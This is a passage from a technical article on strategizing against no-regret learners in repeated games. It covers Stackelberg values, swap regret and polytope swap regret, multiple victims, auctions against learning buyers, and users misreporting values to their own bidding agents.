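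### Dropping the attacker's condition

If only the victim has low regret, only the victim's inequalities have to hold. In the first section's game, the victim chooses the row and its payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 5 | 1, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

The victim never plays Up in a CCE of this game, as explained earlier, so the attacker earns nothing. That result depends on the CCE condition for the attacker. The condition for the victim requires only that, when the victim plays Up, the attacker plays Right at least as often as Left. The victim can therefore play Up every time while the attacker plays Left half the time, which earns the attacker 2.5.

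The attacker can get almost this much by playing Left 49% of the time in every round. The victim then earns 0.51 on average from Up and 0.49 from Down, so a no-regret victim learns to play Up, and the attacker averages about 2.45. The attacker has high regret, since always playing Left against the same victim actions would have earned it almost 5. But if it had always played Left, the victim would have learned to play Down. Regret is calculated with the other player's actions held fixed, so it is a poor guide for a player who can influence them.

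The Stackelberg value is the payoff a player gets by committing first to the best possible policy, when the other player best-responds and breaks ties in the first player's favour. Here the attacker's Stackelberg value is 2.5, which is at least as high as the attacker's payoff in any Nash equilibrium.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that an attacker can get almost its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, provided the learner has no weakly dominated actions. The attacker plays its Stackelberg policy with a small change that makes the desired response strictly best for the learner, as the 49% does above. If the learner runs Hedge with a suitable learning rate, its average regret after a million rounds is at most about 0.0017. Down earns the learner 0.02 less per round than the desired response, so the learner plays it in at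 most about 8% of rounds, and the attacker averages at least 2.24.

This calculation requires the attacker to know the victim's payoffs. An attacker who doesn't know them must experiment, and the time this takes depends on the victim's algorithm. According to *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026), a polynomial number of rounds is enough against a learner with low swap regret, but some games require exponentially many rounds against certain mean-based learners.

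### Beating the Stackelberg value

Deng, Schneider and Sivan found a game in which an attacker can earn more than its Stackelberg value against a mean-based learner such as Hedge, by exploiting its reliance on past averages. The attacker now chooses the row and its payoff comes first:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

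The attacker wants to play Bottom while the victim plays Right. If it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the victim's best response is Middle, and the attacker loses 2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, the victim's best response is Left, which earns the attacker 0, or Right, which earns it at most 0 on average. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

Suppose instead that the attacker plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. For simplicity, let the victim always play the action with the highest total so far, breaking ties in the attacker's favour. The totals show what each action would have earned the victim by the end of each phase:

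| Rounds | Attacker | Victim | Totals for Left, Middle, Right | Attacker earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1–500** | Top | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 |
| **501–550** | Bottom | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 |
| **551–1,000** | Bottom | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 |

The attacker averages 0.9 per round. Middle is the victim's best response throughout the second half, but the victim avoids it until the game ends because it performed poorly in the first half. Real mean-based learners switch more gradually, which reduces the attacker's gain by a fraction that vanishes as the game gets longer. Deng and colleagues also let the payoff of 0.1 shrink towards 0, and the attacker's average then approaches 1.

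The victim earns 0 in total, and no fixed action would have earned more, so it has no external regret. But playing Middle every time it played Right would have earned it 450 more, so its average swap regret is 0.45.

The attacker has no external regret either, because always playing Bottom against the same victim actions would also have earned 900. The record is therefore a full CCE, and an analyst who computed the attacker's best CCE would have allowed for an outcome at least this good. However, the CCE conditions don't describe the order of play that produces this outcome. If the attacker had actually played Bottom in every round, the victim would have learned to play Middle, and the attacker would have lost 2 per round.

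### Why low swap regret protects the victim

Deng and colleagues proved that the Stackelberg value is also the most the attacker can average in the long run if any of three conditions holds:

- The game is zero-sum. The victim earns at least its maximin value minus its regret, which limits what is left for the attacker.
- The victim has only two actions. Low external regret then implies low swap regret, just as every CCE of a two-action game is a CE. In the first game above, 2.5 is therefore the attacker's limit.
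- The victim has low swap regret.

We can prove the last result by grouping the rounds by the victim's action. Within each group, the attacker plays some average mix of actions. If the victim's action is a best response to that mix, the attacker's average payoff in the group is at most its Stackelberg value. If the victim's action is not a best response, the victim could have gained by replacing it throughout the group, which low swap regret rules out in all but a small share of rounds.

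Hartline explains that this defeats the attack in the example because a learner with low swap regret judges each action by the rounds in which it used that action. When it switches to Right, it starts a fresh comparison in which Middle earns 1 more than Right every round. It soon moves to Middle, and the attacker loses 2 per round.

Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, proved that a learner also needs low swap regret to be protected in every game. If some sequence of payoffs can make the learner incur total swap regret R, there is a game where the attacker earns R/2 more than its Stackelberg value. The attacker's payoff in this game is half of what the learner would gain from the best rule for replacing its actions. A best-responding learner would gain nothing from any replacement, so the Stackelberg value is at most 0, but the attacker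 can recreate the harmful sequence and earn R/2.

In the example, this construction gives the attacker a payoff of −½ for Top with Right, ½ for Bottom with Right and 0 otherwise. Over the same 1,000 rounds, the attacker then earns 225, half of the victim's swap regret. A learner with high swap regret is exploitable only in games where its mistakes benefit the attacker.

All these limits apply to the attacker's gain and may not apply to the victim's loss. A no-regret victim is guaranteed roughly its maximin value over a long game, and it gets little more than that in the first game.

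### Finding the best attack

Against a mean-based learner, the attacker mainly needs to track the total that each victim action would have earned so far. Deng and colleagues therefore describe the attack as steering a point through a space where each coordinate is one of these totals and the victim's action depends on which is largest. They left open how to find the best route.

*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always find a sequence of actions for the attacker whose average payoff per round is within a certain constant of the best possible. This holds for every deterministic mean-based learner whose parameter γ shrinks fast enough, even if the attacker knows the learner's algorithm and may randomise.

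The proof starts from the problem of finding a large set of points in a network with no two directly connected. To collect a reward at a point, the attacker must first "activate" it by making a victim action look good. Activating connected points triggers other victim actions that limit the reward. The number of actions in these games grows with the number of rounds, so the result offers little protection in small games, where a simple plan like the one above may work well.

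Zero-sum games are easier for the attacker but offer less profit. By best-responding to the victim's current probabilities in each round, the attacker earns at least the value of the game, and the victim's regret limits how much more any strategy could earn. Against Hedge with learning rate η, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis describe two sources of extra profit over T rounds: the time the victim takes to abandon bad actions, which yields on the order of 1/η, and its delayed reactions, which yield on the order of ηT. If η is about 1/√T, both are about √T, so the extra profit per round goes to zero as T grows.

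### Victims with private information

A victim may know something that affects its payoffs and that the attacker cannot see, such as how much it values an item. Mansour and colleagues call each possible value of this information a context, or type. They show that using a separate low-swap-regret learner for each type is not enough.

Suppose a victim has one of two equally likely types. It can bet that the attacker will play A, bet on B, or play safe. A correct bet earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Playing safe earns 0.75 for the first type and 0.6 for the second. The attacker earns 1 when the first type bets or the second type plays safe, and 0 otherwise.

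If the attacker plays A with a fixed probability, the first type bets only if that probability is at most 0.25 or at least 0.75. The second type plays safe only if the probability is between 0.4 and 0.6. The attacker can meet only one of these conditions at a time, so its Stackelberg value is ½.

Now suppose the attacker alternates between A and B. The first type's learner follows the pattern and always bets correctly, so it has no swap regret. The second type's learner always plays safe and has no swap regret either, because it earns 0.6 where either bet would have averaged 0.5. The attacker earns 1 in every round. Mansour and colleagues prove that, against separate learners, the attacker can average at most what it would get by knowing the type and committing to a different policy for each, which here is also 1.

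Mansour and colleagues propose a stricter measure, polytope swap regret, which treats a plan with one action for each type as a single action. In the example, whenever the victim's plan was "bet on A if the first type, play safe if the second", the attacker played A. Changing the second half of that plan to "bet on A" would have gained the second type 0.4 each time. Low polytope swap regret is enough to hold the attacker to the Stackelberg limit again, and they conjecture that it is also necessary. Their algorithm treats every plan as a separate action, so with ten actions and six types it has to learn about a million plans.

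### Several victims at once

With two or more no-regret victims, the attacker is no longer guaranteed its Stackelberg value. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which the attacker earns strictly less. The paper replaces that guarantee with a correlated Stackelberg value, which assumes that the victims respond to the attacker's policy with a correlated equilibrium instead of a Nash equilibrium.

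Having several victims can also give the attacker new ways to gain, even if each victim has low swap regret. For example, an attacker might earn 1 whenever both drivers in the game of chicken swerve. In a Nash equilibrium, this happens at most 4/9 of the time. But the drivers could follow a four-round cycle in which both swerve twice and then each goes straight once while the other swerves. The record is the CE described earlier, so neither driver has swap regret, and the attacker averages ½ per round. If the drivers' algorithms start this cycle only after a particular sequence of attacker moves, and otherwise play a Nash equilibrium, the attacker gains by making those moves.

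*Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) gives algorithms that prevent this when all the victims use them. The victims track how far average play has drifted from a set of target outcomes, in which they play a Nash equilibrium among themselves in response to a fixed attacker policy. In each round, they compute a Nash equilibrium of an imaginary game where the attacker is rewarded for increasing the drift, and they play their own parts of it. After T rounds, average play is within √(2/T) of the target set, which is 0.01 after 20,000 rounds. A further modification ensures the attacker can do as well with a fixed policy as with a changing one.

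The victims need to know one another's payoffs but not the attacker's. They don't need shared randomness, because everyone can see the attacker's past actions. The main obstacle is that they must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. Collina and colleagues prove that this difficulty is unavoidable in general, because efficient algorithms with the same protection could be used to find approximate Nash equilibria, which would give randomised polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in PPAD.

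### A seller against a learning buyer

Auctions have enough structure to allow less demanding protection. As Hartline recounts, Braverman and colleagues showed in 2018 that a seller who keeps changing its prices can take the entire surplus of a buyer who uses a mean-based learner. The seller's Stackelberg value here is the revenue from the best fixed price.

Cai, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?*, study a buyer in repeated first-price auctions whose value for the item varies randomly. They describe the buyer's policy by the probability of each bid, which makes its expected payoff a concave function of the policy. They show that ordinary low regret does not protect the buyer from exploitation by constructing a case where the buyer does better than every fixed bidding rule, yet the seller earns a constant amount more per auction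 than its best fixed price would bring.

The buyer can remedy this by replacing each round's payoff function with its tangent at the buyer's current policy and running a standard algorithm such as Hedge on the tangents. Each tangent lies above the payoff function, so low regret on the tangents implies low regret on the true payoffs. Cai and colleagues prove that the seller's excess revenue is at most the buyer's regret on the tangents against the rule of always bidding 0.

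For a million auctions with 100 possible bids, this method's bound on total regret is about 2,100, ignoring constants. The bound is 10,000 for online gradient ascent, previously the only method known to combine this kind of protection with regret on the order of √T, and about 178,000 for the earlier approach based on swap regret. A version of the new method also works when the buyer has to estimate how its own values vary.

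### Misleading one's own agent

In online advertising, both sides of a contest may be learning agents that bid for human users. Kolumbus and Nisan ask whether users should tell their own agents the truth about what an item is worth to them. The answer depends on the auction format:

| Format | What the agents learn | Is it best to be truthful? |
|---|---|---|
| **Second-price, one item** | The agent with the higher reported value wins, but pays less than the other's reported value | No |
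| **First-price, one item** | The agent with the higher reported value wins and pays about the other's reported value | Yes |
| **Generalised second-price, several advertising slots** | Much the same as in the second-price auction | No |
| **Generalised first-price, two slots** | Bids rise together, collapse and rise again | No |

In a second-price auction the losing agent's bid sets the price, but an agent that always loses gets no feedback that would lead it to bid its full value every time. Once the stronger Hedge agent has learned to bid above the weaker agent's value, all the weaker agent's bids earn 0, so their relative weights stop changing. The weights are slightly larger on higher bids, because those bids won a few early auctions. The stronger agent's bids spread evenly over the range between the two values, since they all win at the same price.

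In the earlier example, the user who reports a value of 1 instead of 0.4 beats a rival who values the item at 0.5, and gains about 0.13 per auction. The false report in effect commits the user's agent to bidding high. Reporting an even higher value lowers the price further, because the user's agent spends less time making low bids that teach the rival to bid high. Low swap regret would not protect the rival, because the rival's agent cannot win by changing its bids. The user's Stackelberg value is 0.4, since the rival could bid 0 without losing anything, and the user's gain is well within this limit.

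The same lie would fail in a first-price auction. The user's agent would win, but the rival's agent would push the price up to about 0.5, and the user would lose 0.1 each time. This follows from the earlier result about mean-based learners, which assumes that their play converges. Kolumbus and Nisan conjecture from simulations that the result holds for Hedge without this assumption. Agents with low swap regret reach the same outcome, because every CE of the auction has that outcome. However, the simulated bids of two equally strong Hedge agents approached it very slowly.

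Users have more to gain in generalised first-price auctions. Suppose the lower slot attracts half as many clicks as the top one, and both users value a click at 1. In simulations with honest reports, the agents' bids rise almost together to about ½, drop to 0 and start rising again. Each user earns about 0.52, slightly more than the 0.5 in the Nash equilibrium.

If the reports differ, the weaker agent either matches the stronger one's bid or bids close to 0. Kolumbus and Nisan fitted an unproven formula to this pattern and used it to predict what users would report. They predicted that one user would exaggerate as much as possible and earn about 0.83, while the other would report about 0.54 and earn about 0.5. The auctioneer would then get 11% of the total value, compared with 31% under honest reports. If both users exaggerate, both lose money.

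### Which guarantee to ask for, and what it costs

Low external regret is enough for a defender in a two-player zero-sum game or a game where the victim has two actions. In other games between one attacker and one victim, the defender should require low swap regret, or low polytope swap regret if the victim has private information, except in first-price auctions, where the tangent method is enough and takes less computation.

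Minimising swap regret takes more computation and more rounds than minimising external regret. With 100 actions, the standard construction runs 100 copies of Hedge and combines them by solving a system of 100 linear equations in every round. Hartline gives a bound on average swap regret of 2h√(k ln k / T), where h is the range of payoffs, k the number of actions and T the number of rounds. This is √k times the bound on Hedge's external regret, so reaching the same level takes k times as many rounds. With 100 actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the bounds guarantee an average external regret of 0.05 after about 7,400 rounds and the same swap regret after about 740,000.

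Even a learner that minimises swap regret may take a long time to limit an attacker's gains. In another of Hartline's examples, the attacker earns 1 if it plays Up and the victim plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The victim earns 0.01 by playing Right against Up, and 0 otherwise, so the attacker's Stackelberg value is 0. But a victim with an average swap regret of 0.005 could play Left half the time against Up, giving the attacker 0.5 per round. Limiting the attacker to 0.05 per round would require an average swap regret of 0.0005. If the learner has to allow for payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound guarantees this only after about 22 million rounds.

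Regret guarantees of any kind do not generally keep the attacker below its Stackelberg value. A defender can do that only by giving up low regret. For example, a buyer who always bids 0 leaves the seller with no revenue but also misses every purchase that would have been worth making.
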